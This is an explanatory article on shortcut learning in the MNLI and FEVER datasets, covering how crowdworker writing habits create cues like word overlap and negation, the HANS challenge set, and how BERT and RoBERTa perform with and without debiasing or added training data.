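# Shortcut learning in MNLI and FEVER as a test of debiasing methods for BERT and RoBERTa

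## What MNLI and FEVER ask, and why debiasing methods are tested on them

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model gets the right labels from a surface feature of its training data, such as a particular word, without doing the intended task. Much of the research on it in natural language processing uses two large English datasets. MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) contains pairs of sentences, each labeled with the logical relation between them. FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) contains factual claims to check against text from Wikipedia, each labeled with the verdict. In both, a classifier can often predict the correct label without determining how the two texts relate. Debiasing methods change the training data, the loss or the model so that the classifier relies less on such features. "Bias" here means a regularity in a dataset, not social prejudice. Researchers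 usually test these methods on BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models from 2018 and 2019.

### Natural language inference and MNLI

In natural language inference, a classifier receives a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, and neutral if the premise does neither. One MNLI premise, from the 9/11 Commission report, is "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11". The hypothesis is "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11", and the label is entailment. A hypothesis that the controller had heard nothing from the aircraft would be a contradiction, and one that the controller was new to the job would be neutral.

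In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) took MNLI's premises from existing texts in ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses for each premise: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. This kept the three labels equally frequent, but it also meant that workers knew the label before writing each hypothesis. Any habit they share when inventing something false, such as adding a negation, therefore becomes a pattern in the dataset.

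MNLI has 392,702 training pairs, 20,000 development pairs and 20,000 test pairs. The training pairs come from only five of the ten genres. Half of the development and test pairs come from the same five genres ("matched") and half from the other five ("mismatched"). Four more workers labelled each development and test pair, and the official label is the majority of their four labels and the writer's. Individual labels agreed with the official one 88.7% of the time. Nobody relabelled the training pairs, so each keeps the label its writer was asked to write for.

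### Fact verification and FEVER

FEVER's classification task has the same structure. The classifier receives a claim and some evidence, and predicts whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does not settle it (labelled NotEnoughInfo). *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) reproduces an example with the claim "Rogue appears in Canadian comic books". The evidence is a Wikipedia sentence describing Rogue as a superhero in American comic books from Marvel, and the label is Refuted.

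A character could appear in both countries' comics, but the annotators worked to a looser standard than logical contradiction. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, told them to ask whether the selected sentences gave stronger reason to believe the claim true or false. The same guidance recommended NotEnoughInfo for "Shakira is Canadian" when the evidence was only that she is a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. The two decisions seem slightly inconsistent, and the border between Refuted and NotEnoughInfo is less clear than the label names suggest.

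Thorne and colleagues built FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims, in two stages. In the first, annotators received a sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote claims that each contained a single fact. They then altered those claims in up to six ways: rephrasing, negating, substituting something similar or dissimilar, and making the claim more specific or more general. For instance, the guidelines list "Obama has never been to the UK before" as a negation of "Barack Obama toured the UK" and "Barack Obama visited France" as a similar substitution. In the second stage, annotators labelled each claim and marked the sentences that justified the label, knowing which page the claim came from but not which sentence.

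Unlike MNLI's hypothesis writers, FEVER's claim writers were not given a label to write for. The type of alteration still largely determines the label, since negating a true claim tends to produce one that Wikipedia refutes. In trials, Thorne and colleagues found that most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", so the team redesigned the interface to highlight that word and discourage its use.

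Of FEVER's 145,449 training claims, 80,035 are labeled Supported, 29,775 Refuted and 35,639 NotEnoughInfo. The development and test sets have equal numbers of each label. A model that always answered "Supported" would be right on 55% of the training claims and a third of the test claims.

The full FEVER task is harder than this because a system has to find the evidence itself. Bekoulis and colleagues divide the task into document retrieval, sentence retrieval and claim verification. Thorne and colleagues' first system for all three steps labelled 50.91% of test claims correctly, but only 31.87% when a correct Supported or Refuted verdict also needed correct evidence. Its classifier reached 80.82% on the development set when given the annotators' evidence, so most of the difficulty lay in finding the evidence.

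Debiasing papers use only FEVER's claim verification step and supply the evidence instead of requiring a search for it, which turns FEVER into a sentence-pair task like MNLI. Their FEVER accuracies are therefore not comparable with scores on the full task. *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) also describes the dataset as 311,000 claim–evidence pairs rather than counting claims, presumably because one claim can appear with several pieces of evidence.

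Annotators recorded no evidence for NotEnoughInfo claims, so Thorne and colleagues substituted either a sentence from the Wikipedia page closest to the claim or a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia. The classifier's accuracy on supplied evidence was 80.82% with sentences from the closest page and 88.00% with random sentences, probably because a random sentence is usually on a different topic from the claim, and that mismatch is enough to identify the label.

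### Shortcuts, standard fine-tuning and challenge sets

A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine the correct answer. The word "never" is an example in MNLI. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high with the word as without it, but a sentence containing "never" can still follow from its premise.

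Ravuru and Srivastava write the statistical half of this definition as

$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y),$$

where $Y$ is the label and $A$ the feature: knowing the feature changes the probability of the label. Taken alone, the condition also holds for every legitimately useful feature. What makes a feature a shortcut is that it does not settle the answer, and that is a judgement about the task which no count over the data can supply. They also keep a correlation in the dataset apart from a trained model's reliance on it. A model may ignore a cue that is plainly there.

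Standard fine-tuning gives a model good reason not to ignore it. The procedure takes a pretrained model and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is an input pair, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's probabilities for the labels, and $\ell$ is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. This is called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Every example has the same weight in the average. Suppose a cue points to the right label in 90 of 100 examples. Following the cue lowers the loss on those 90 at once, and the other ten are only a tenth of the terms in the average. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, call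 examples like those ten "minority examples". A pair with high word overlap and the label contradiction is one, because most MNLI pairs labelled entailment have high overlap.

In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on the dataset's own development or test set. Those examples were collected in the same way as the training data, so the shortcuts still work on them, and a model can score high either by doing the task or by following the cue. A challenge set, which papers often call an "out-of-distribution set", is a test set built so that a model relying on a given shortcut does badly. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) reports typical accuracies for BERT after standard fine-tuning: 84.5% on MNLI's development set and 61.5% on its challenge set, and 85.6% and 63.1% on the corresponding sets for FEVER.

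Utama and colleagues describe the aim of debiasing as a classifier that does not "mainly" use the biased features when it computes the label. The word "mainly" matters because a cue that correlates with the label carries real information about in-distribution examples, and a model that ignores it entirely may lose accuracy on them. Papers therefore report both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

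### BERT and RoBERTa

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) developed BERT at Google. It is a transformer encoder, a neural network that turns a text into one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), with each vector depending on the words to the left and right. Pretraining needs no labels. The training program picks 15% of the tokens for prediction and hides some of them, and the model has to recover the originals. The model also learns to predict whether one passage really followed another in the source text. To fine-tune BERT on MNLI or FEVER, a researcher joins the two texts with a separator into a single sequence, feeds the final vector of a special first token into a new output layer with one score per label, and trains all the parameters together. Both texts pass through the network at once, so it can compare them word by word from the first layer. The network can use this comparison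 for inference, but it can just as easily use it to detect that the two texts share words.

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained differently. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, concluded that BERT was undertrained, and changed the amount of text, the sequence length and the training objective. Both models come in base and large sizes. The table draws on Devlin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues.

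| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 16 GB: books and English Wikipedia | 160 GB: the same, plus news, web pages and stories |
| Sequence length | 128 tokens for 90% of steps, then 512 | Full-length sequences of up to 512 tokens throughout |
| Objective | Hidden tokens and next-sentence prediction | Hidden tokens only |
| Choice of hidden tokens | Fixed before training, in ten versions | New each time |
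| Steps and batch size | 1,000,000 steps of 256 sequences | 500,000 steps of about 8,000 sequences |
| Base size | 12 layers, 110 million parameters | 12 layers, about 125 million parameters |
| Large size | 24 layers, 340 million parameters | 24 layers, 355 million parameters |
| MNLI development accuracy, large size | 86.6% | 90.2% |

RoBERTa's extra parameters come from its larger vocabulary, but the source of its extra accuracy is less clear. When pretrained on only BERT's original 16 GB of text, the large RoBERTa model already reached 89.0% on MNLI, so about two thirds of the gain came before any new data was added. But that run still processed roughly three times as many sequences as BERT's pretraining, and the sequences were longer. The value of next-sentence prediction is also disputed. Devlin and colleagues introduced it for tasks that depend on the relation between two sentences,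 such as inference, and reported that it helped. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a base-size model did slightly better on MNLI without it (84.7% against 84.0%), but the input format changed as well. If RoBERTa does better than BERT on a challenge set, we therefore can't tell from that comparison alone which difference in pretraining was responsible.

### Why researchers chose these datasets

Debiasing methods are tested on MNLI and FEVER partly because the datasets are large. Devlin and colleagues observed that the choice of training settings affected results far less on training sets of more than 100,000 examples than on small ones, where the large BERT was sometimes unstable. Large datasets also contain a useful number of minority examples. If a shortcut failed on only 5% of MNLI's training pairs, a debiasing method would still have nearly 20,000 examples to learn from. Despite the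 dataset's size, Devlin and colleagues estimate that a run takes only a few hours on one graphics processor, so researchers can repeat the experiment. Wang and colleagues and Korakakis and colleagues both average their results over five runs.

The shortcuts are also well documented, which matters because many debiasing methods need a description of the cue they are supposed to counter. In MNLI, word overlap is correlated with entailment, and negation with contradiction. In FEVER, the wording of the claim predicts the verdict. Ravuru and Srivastava recently rediscovered the two MNLI cues by having a language model propose surface patterns from unlabelled examples, then testing statistically which patterns were correlated with which label. The language model may well have been trained on papers about MNLI, so the rediscovery is not fully independent, but the statistical tests were run on the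 data itself.

HANS tests whether models trained on MNLI rely on word overlap, and FEVER-Symmetric tests whether models trained on FEVER rely on the wording of the claim. These challenge sets give researchers an agreed way to measure whether a debiasing method reduces a model's use of these shortcuts.

Testing on both datasets also covers two kinds of cue. Word overlap in MNLI is a relation between the premise and the hypothesis, so a model needs both sentences to detect it. The cue in FEVER is in the claim itself, so a model can exploit it without any evidence. A debiasing method built around one kind of cue may do nothing about the other, so success on both datasets is better evidence for a method than success on only one. The two kinds don't divide perfectly between the datasets, because MNLI also has a negation cue that a model can detect from the hypothesis alone.

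Many papers add a third task, the Quora Question Pairs dataset (QQP), which has 362,000 pairs of questions labelled as duplicates or not. Its challenge set, PAWS, contains pairs of questions that share most of their words but differ in meaning. Word overlap is again the cue, here for duplication, so QQP mainly tests whether a result on overlap in inference also holds for paraphrase.

BERT and RoBERTa have not been leading models for years, but papers from 2025 and 2026 still use them. Korakakis and colleagues run their main experiments on BERT-base and test larger models, with up to three billion parameters, in a side comparison. Ravuru and Srivastava use far more capable language models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, to edit test sentences and check the edits, but the classifiers they examine are BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. Researchers stay with the old models so that they can compare their results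 with earlier ones. Wang and colleagues keep BERT-base because previous work used it, and they copy most of the scores for about a dozen rival methods from the original papers. With a newer model, they would have had to rerun all of those methods.

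## Word overlap in MNLI and the HANS test

In MNLI, a hypothesis that uses only words from its premise usually follows from it. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", and a model could label that pair correctly by working out who paid whom or by noticing that the hypothesis has no new words. If the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", the overlap is the same but the hypothesis no longer follows, so only a model that works out who paid whom gets the label right. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built the challenge set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around pairs of this kind in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019).

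### Three overlap heuristics

McCoy and colleagues proposed three heuristics that a model trained on MNLI might follow. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails every hypothesis made from its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails every unbroken run of its words. Under the constituent heuristic, it entails every complete phrase or clause in its parse tree, the diagram of how its words group together.

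The three cases are nested, because a complete clause of the premise is an unbroken run of its words, and an unbroken run contains only words from the premise. A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic therefore makes every mistake the other two would cause, whereas a model that follows only the constituent heuristic could still classify the example with the judge and the actor correctly. For each heuristic, the table gives a pair on which it fails and the number of MNLI training pairs that McCoy and colleagues found to support and contradict it.

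| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | MNLI pairs for | MNLI pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

The 261 pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic include the 72 that contradict the subsequence heuristic, and those 72 include the 58 that contradict the constituent heuristic. Lexical overlap gives the correct label for 89% of the pairs it applies to, and the other two heuristics do so for about 95%.

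A model can also learn little about word order from many of the contradicting pairs. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can fit all of these by learning a second shortcut, that a negation in only the premise means contradiction, and keep the overlap heuristic for everything else. The remaining 128 pairs make up about one in 3,000 of MNLI's training examples. In one of them, the premise is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis is "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

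The number depends on how one counts. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI whose premise contains every word of the hypothesis. This is nearly three times as many, but still under 0.2% of the training set.

### How HANS was built

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates, five on which the heuristic gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all, half of them entailments. One subsequence template combines a premise of the form "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". The three groups do not overlap. In the lexical overlap group, the hypothesis is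 never an unbroken run of words from the premise, and in the subsequence group it is never a constituent of the premise.

McCoy and colleagues also chose vocabulary in which the nouns, mostly occupations, are plausible subjects and objects for the verbs. Otherwise, a model could reject "The book read the student" without using the premise, because books do not read. They also controlled for the constructions in which a verb can appear. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model trained only on examples where "believe" takes a person as its object could hardly have learned that. Where a template depends on such information, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each relevant construction.

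HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the border between contradiction and neutral is often unclear for its sentences. For example, given the premise "The judge helped the actor", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral, since both may be true. But a reader would normally take the premise to imply that the actor didn't help the judge, and MNLI's annotators used a loose enough standard to call that a contradiction. To score an MNLI model on HANS, a researcher takes the most probable of its three labels and counts both contradiction and neutral as non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues also tried adding the probabilities of contradiction and neutral, and merging the two labels before training, but neither changed the results much.

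### Reading a HANS score

Because half the pairs are entailments, overall accuracy $A$ is the average of accuracy on entailed pairs, $E$, and accuracy on non-entailed pairs, $N$:

$$A = \frac{E + N}{2}.$$

A model that always answers "entailment" has $E = 100\%$ and $N = 0\%$, so it scores 50%. A model that picks one of MNLI's three labels at random also scores 50%, but with $E = 33\%$ and $N = 67\%$, because two of the three labels count as non-entailment. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021) point out in *Generalization in NLI* that random guessing favours non-entailment in this way.

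Suppose a paper reports 62.4% overall and the model is right on 98% of entailed pairs. Its accuracy on non-entailed pairs is then

$$N = 2 \times 62.4\% - 98\% = 26.8\%.$$

The overall score is 12 points above chance, but on pairs where the heuristics fail, the model is right about a quarter of the time, well below chance. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) reports nearly the same split for BERT-base after standard fine-tuning, with scores of 98.5% on entailed pairs, 29.3% on non-entailed pairs and 63.9% overall.

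Improvements in the overall HANS score also need to be broken down by label. Rajaee and colleagues raised BERT's score to 65.8% by fine-tuning it for 20 epochs (passes over the training data) instead of three, and to 66.9% by using product of experts, a debiasing method. BERT scored 99.0% on entailed pairs and 32.6% on non-entailed pairs after the longer training, and 71.6% and 62.2% with product of experts. Compared with the longer training, product of experts greatly reduced BERT's preference for "entailment", but BERT lost nearly as many correct answers on entailed pairs as it gained on non-entailed ones.

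### What BERT and people scored

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI along with three older models: one that ignores word order, one that reads the words in sequence, and SPINN, which receives a parse tree with each sentence. BERT classified 84% of MNLI's test pairs correctly. It scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequence and 16% for constituent on the non-entailed half of HANS, and none of the older models exceeded 11% on any of the three. BERT scored between 95% and 99% on the entailed pairs, so its average across the six groups was about 55%.

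BERT's few successes came mostly from certain constructions. It was right on 39% of the non-entailed pairs built on a conjunction, such as the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor". When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, it was right on 0%. With premises like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it was right about half the time when the hypothesis was "The doctor resigned", but never when it was "The lawyer danced". The 0% for swaps was partly due to chance in one training run, since McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times and got accuracies from 0% to 66% on them.

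BERT did worse on subsequence pairs than on constituent pairs, which is odd because the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic. McCoy and colleagues suggest that their subsequence constructions may be harder, or that BERT learned the broad rule and made exceptions to it. Another possible reason is that MNLI has fewer counterexamples specific to the subsequence heuristic. Subtracting the nested counts leaves only 14 training pairs that contradict it without also contradicting the constituent heuristic, compared with 58 that contradict the constituent heuristic. But the number of counterexamples can't be the whole explanation, because the same subtraction leaves 189 pairs that contradict only the lexical overlap heuristic, and BERT did no better on lexical overlap pairs than on constituent pairs.

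To check that the test was fair, McCoy and colleagues gave parts of it to people. Three linguists who had not seen HANS before averaged 97%. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, lower than the 92% that an earlier study found for workers on MNLI, even though the 76% excludes the 105 of 200 participants who failed at least one simple control question. Some of the sentences are known to mislead readers. In a psycholinguistic experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" said that Jerry had played the violin.

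However, the crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). They found HANS hard, but unlike BERT, they did not answer "entailment" nearly every time. Recent replications still find this bias in BERT. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that BERT-base answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS and scored 52% overall, which implies about 97% accuracy on entailed pairs and 7% on non-entailed pairs.

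### Training on HANS-like examples

McCoy and colleagues next tested whether different training data would fix the problem. They generated 30,000 new pairs from the same thirty constructions and added them to MNLI, increasing the training set by about 8%. BERT then scored 100%, rounded to the nearest point, on all six groups of HANS. Its MNLI accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% without the new pairs.

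BERT-base can therefore learn to label these sentences, but it might have done so by memorising thirty templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments, each time leaving six of the thirty constructions out of the added data and testing the model on those six. The table shows BERT's accuracy on each of the fifteen non-entailed constructions after training on MNLI alone and after training on MNLI plus HANS-like data that left out that construction.

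| Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | MNLI alone | Construction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lexical overlap** | | | |
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 100% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 25% | 97% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 18% | 84% |
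| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% | 8% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 0% |
| **Subsequence** | | | |
| The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 2% | 10% |
| The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6% | 39% |
| The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | 1% | 93% |
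| The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0% | 7% |
| Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | 10% | 57% |
| **Constituent** | | | |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 50% | 100% |
| Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0% | 17% |
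| The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% | 98% |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 1% | 44% |
| Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 8% | 84% |

Transfer was good for some constructions and almost absent for others. With passives, BERT seems to have learned a new shortcut, using the passive form itself to predict the label. When the only passives in the added data were entailed, BERT got 0% on non-entailed passives. When McCoy and colleagues included only the non-entailed passives instead, it got 0% on entailed ones. BERT may have learned a similar shortcut for conjunctions, since its accuracy on non-entailed conjunctions fell from 39% to 8% when the added data still included entailed ones.

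Even a high score in the last column can be misleading. BERT got all of the withheld "unless" pairs right, but in the same experiment it got only 3% of withheld pairs like "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors", which entails that the banker ran. It seems to have answered "non-entailment" whichever word introduced the clause. The result for adverbs is more convincing, because BERT scored 84% on withheld sentences with words like "probably" and 96% on withheld sentences with words like "certainly".

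McCoy and colleagues also tried another research group's word-overlap test, which uses comparisons such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. HANS contains no comparisons and has a different vocabulary. The full set of HANS-like examples raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% when the sentences were short, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long. The gain may have been smaller for long sentences because HANS sentences are mostly short.

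### Too little signal, or a limit of the model?

BERT's failure on HANS could come from MNLI, which has few examples in which word order changes the answer, or from BERT, which may not represent sentence structure well enough to learn from them. McCoy and colleagues attributed the failure mostly to the data. Other work had found that the same pretrained BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. BERT probably had the information it needed for the swapped sentences but had not learned from MNLI to use it for inference. But they did not think the data was the only cause. SPINN, trained on the same MNLI pairs, did slightly better than the two other older models on the subsequence and constituent groups, so MNLI must contain some signal that those models failed to use.

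Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested the two explanations in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. If BERT already represents sentence structure, a few examples of one construction should be enough to make it use that structure, and its performance on other constructions should improve too. If it doesn't, it should need many examples of each construction. The researchers took hypotheses from MNLI, swapped subject and object, and added the original and the swapped sentence to the training set as a non-entailed pair. One pair had the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection".

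Adding 405 such pairs, about 0.1% of MNLI's size, raised accuracy on the subject-object swaps in HANS from 19% to 100%. With 1,215 pairs, accuracy also rose from 41% to 89% on non-entailed sentences with prepositional phrases and from 33% to 83% on those with relative clauses, although the added pairs targeted neither construction. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words did not help. MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%.

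All the swapped pairs were labeled non-entailment, so BERT might just have become less likely to predict "entailment". This did happen to some extent. With 1,215 pairs, accuracy on the entailed lexical overlap pairs fell from 96% to 77%. Averaging the entailed and non-entailed accuracies for each construction helps separate this shift from a real improvement in distinguishing entailed from non-entailed pairs. The average rose from about 70% to 87% for prepositional phrases and from 66% to 86% for relative clauses, so BERT did improve on both. For passives it fell from about 50% to 40%. Min and colleagues conclude that pretraining may not have given BERT a usable representation of passives, in which case it would need many more examples to learn one. However, BERT did reach 100% on passives after training with the 30,000 HANS-like pairs when both entailed and non-entailed pairs were present.

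Tu and colleagues removed counterexamples instead of adding them, deleting the non-entailed MNLI training pairs with the most word overlap. After they had deleted 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, whereas deleting the same amount at random made no difference. The deleted pairs far outnumber the 727 with complete overlap, so pairs with high but incomplete overlap presumably help too. After fine-tuning on the same MNLI data, BERT-base scored 62.5% on HANS with pretraining and 49.9% without it. On this account, pretraining lets BERT learn about word order from a small number of counterexamples.

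One result from Rajaee and colleagues does not fit this account neatly. They trained BERT on MNLI and then again on about 66,000 pairs that a simpler model had failed to learn or had learned and forgotten. Removing the non-entailed pairs with complete word overlap from the second round made little difference to the improvement on HANS. However, BERT had already seen those pairs in the first round, so the experiment does not show that it could improve as much without them.

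Larger models also do better with no change to the data. In one of Bhargava and colleagues' two sets of experiments, the four smallest versions of BERT scored between 50% and 51% on HANS, BERT-base 54% and BERT-large 72%. RoBERTa-base also does better than BERT-base. Since all of these models learned from the same MNLI pairs, the data alone can't explain BERT-base's failure. The evidence fits a combination of the two explanations, in which MNLI contains a weak signal and how much a model learns from it depends on the model's size and pretraining. Adding data can make up for a weaker model, at least on constructions similar to those added. GPT-4o, which Min, Yang and Wein prompted without fine-tuning it on MNLI, scored 82%, but it differs from BERT in too many ways to tell which differences explain its higher score.

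### Is HANS too artificial and too narrow?

HANS contains sentences that people wouldn't normally write, such as "The tourists by the actor called the authors", and its thirty templates are easy to learn. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 HANS examples, all of them quickly reached 100% accuracy. The models had difficulty reaching 90% with the same number of examples from PAWS, the challenge set for question pairs. HANS sentences are also shorter, averaging 9 words compared with 21 in PAWS.

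Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that word overlap, unlike a stray punctuation mark, is relevant to inference. Replacing a shared word with an unrelated one usually changes the label, so a researcher cannot test for the shortcut by removing the overlap and checking that the prediction stays the same. HANS instead keeps the overlap complete and changes the label by other means, such as a passive or the word "probably". Such constructions are rare in MNLI, so a model may fail on HANS because it has not learned them rather than because it relies on overlap.

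Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with pairs from MNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words appear in the premise. BERT-base correctly classified only 12.9% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS, but 82.5% of those from MNLI. By that measure, the overlap shortcut looks like a fairly small problem in ordinary data.

Rajaee and colleagues' results suggest that the difference has more to do with the amount of overlap than with artificial sentences. They tested BERT on SNLI, an earlier inference dataset with human-written hypotheses, and grouped the pairs by the share of hypothesis words found in the premise. On non-entailed pairs with at least 80% but not complete overlap, BERT was right 83.0% of the time, almost the same as on Joshi and colleagues' MNLI pairs. When the overlap was complete, accuracy dropped to 13.3%, almost the same as on HANS. One such pair has the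 premise "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and the hypothesis "The young man is giving the old man a hug", which contains no unusual grammar. SNLI probably has few pairs like this, and some may be mislabeled, but the drop is too large to be explained by HANS's templates.

This answers much of the criticism that HANS is artificial, but it supports the criticism that HANS is narrow. McCoy and colleagues found complete overlap in only 0.6% of MNLI's training pairs, and a single hypothesis word that is absent from the premise may be enough to stop BERT from nearly always answering "entailment". HANS also has no pairs with low overlap, where Rajaee and colleagues found the opposite error. When fewer than a fifth of the hypothesis words appeared in the premise, BERT was right on 96.7% of non-entailed pairs but only 55.5% of entailed ones. A model could therefore score 100% on HANS and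 still treat a lack of shared words as evidence against entailment.

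## Labels that one sentence gives away: MNLI hypotheses and FEVER claims

Some of MNLI's cues are in the hypothesis alone, unlike word overlap, which involves both the premise and the hypothesis. FEVER has similar cues in the claim. Researchers find these cues by giving a classifier only the hypothesis or claim. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so if a classifier given only hypotheses does better than always choosing the most frequent label, something in the hypotheses predicts the label.

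### MNLI without the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues ran this test with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that ignores word order beyond two-word sequences. From the hypothesis alone, it correctly labelled 53.9% of MNLI's matched test pairs and 52.3% of the mismatched ones, whereas always choosing the most frequent label would have scored about 35%. The mismatched pairs come from genres not in the training data, so the classifier can't have depended much on genre-specific vocabulary. On SNLI, whose hypotheses crowdworkers wrote in much the same way, it scored 67%.

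Poliak and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same hypothesis-only approach on ten inference datasets. They call it a degenerate solution because the task is supposed to depend on the relation between two texts. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019), the model from Poliak and colleagues did better than always predicting the most frequent label on six of the ten.

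Some of the cues carry over between datasets. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, a dataset whose hypotheses people wrote to fool a model. RoBERTa trained only on ANLI's hypotheses appears to have scored 51.9% on MNLI's matched pairs and 54.5% on its mismatched pairs, again without any premises. fastText did about as well after training on MNLI itself. The two datasets must therefore have some cues in common, but the similar scores don't show that their cues are equally strong, because RoBERTa is a much stronger classifier than fastText.

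### Why the writing task produces cues

The crowdworkers who wrote MNLI's hypotheses knew which label each one was for, and they tended to write differently for each label. Gururangan and colleagues illustrate this with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". The entailed hypothesis is "There are animals outdoors", the neutral one is "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and the contradiction is "The pets are sitting on a couch".

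For the entailment, the writer replaced "dogs" and "field" with more general words, which is a safe way to write something that must be true. For the neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose that is not in the premise. For the contradiction, they put the animals somewhere else. All three are sensible responses to the instructions, but if thousands of hypotheses follow the same strategies, a general word like "outdoors" becomes evidence for entailment regardless of the premise.

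Negation is the best-known cue of this kind. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, list "nobody", "no" and "not" as words that often accompany contradiction. Their example pairs the premise "Kids work at computers with a teacher's help" with the hypothesis "There is no teacher in the room". Denying part of the premise is probably the quickest way to write something false, and it usually takes a negative word. Writers have less reason to use one in an entailed hypothesis, since most premises state what happened rather than what didn't.

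Gururangan and colleagues present the influence of the task as a conjecture. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts* adds that workers may use such strategies to save effort, and *HypoNLI* (2020) likewise traces the cues to giving workers a premise and a label and asking for a hypothesis. None of this is a controlled test, which would need a second version of MNLI collected with different instructions. The explanation is still plausible because it predicts which words should go with which label. *HypoNLI* mentions possible remedies, such as encouraging workers to vary their wording or collecting data over several rounds, but these can only help with new datasets.

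### MNLI-hard

Gururangan and colleagues used their hypothesis-only fastText classifier to divide the test sets. The pairs it labelled correctly became the "easy" set and the rest the "hard" set, now usually called MNLI-hard. The classifier was right on 53.9% of the matched pairs, so about 46% of them are hard. The strongest of the three older models they tested scored 77.0% on all matched pairs, 87.6% on the easy ones and 64.1% on the hard ones.

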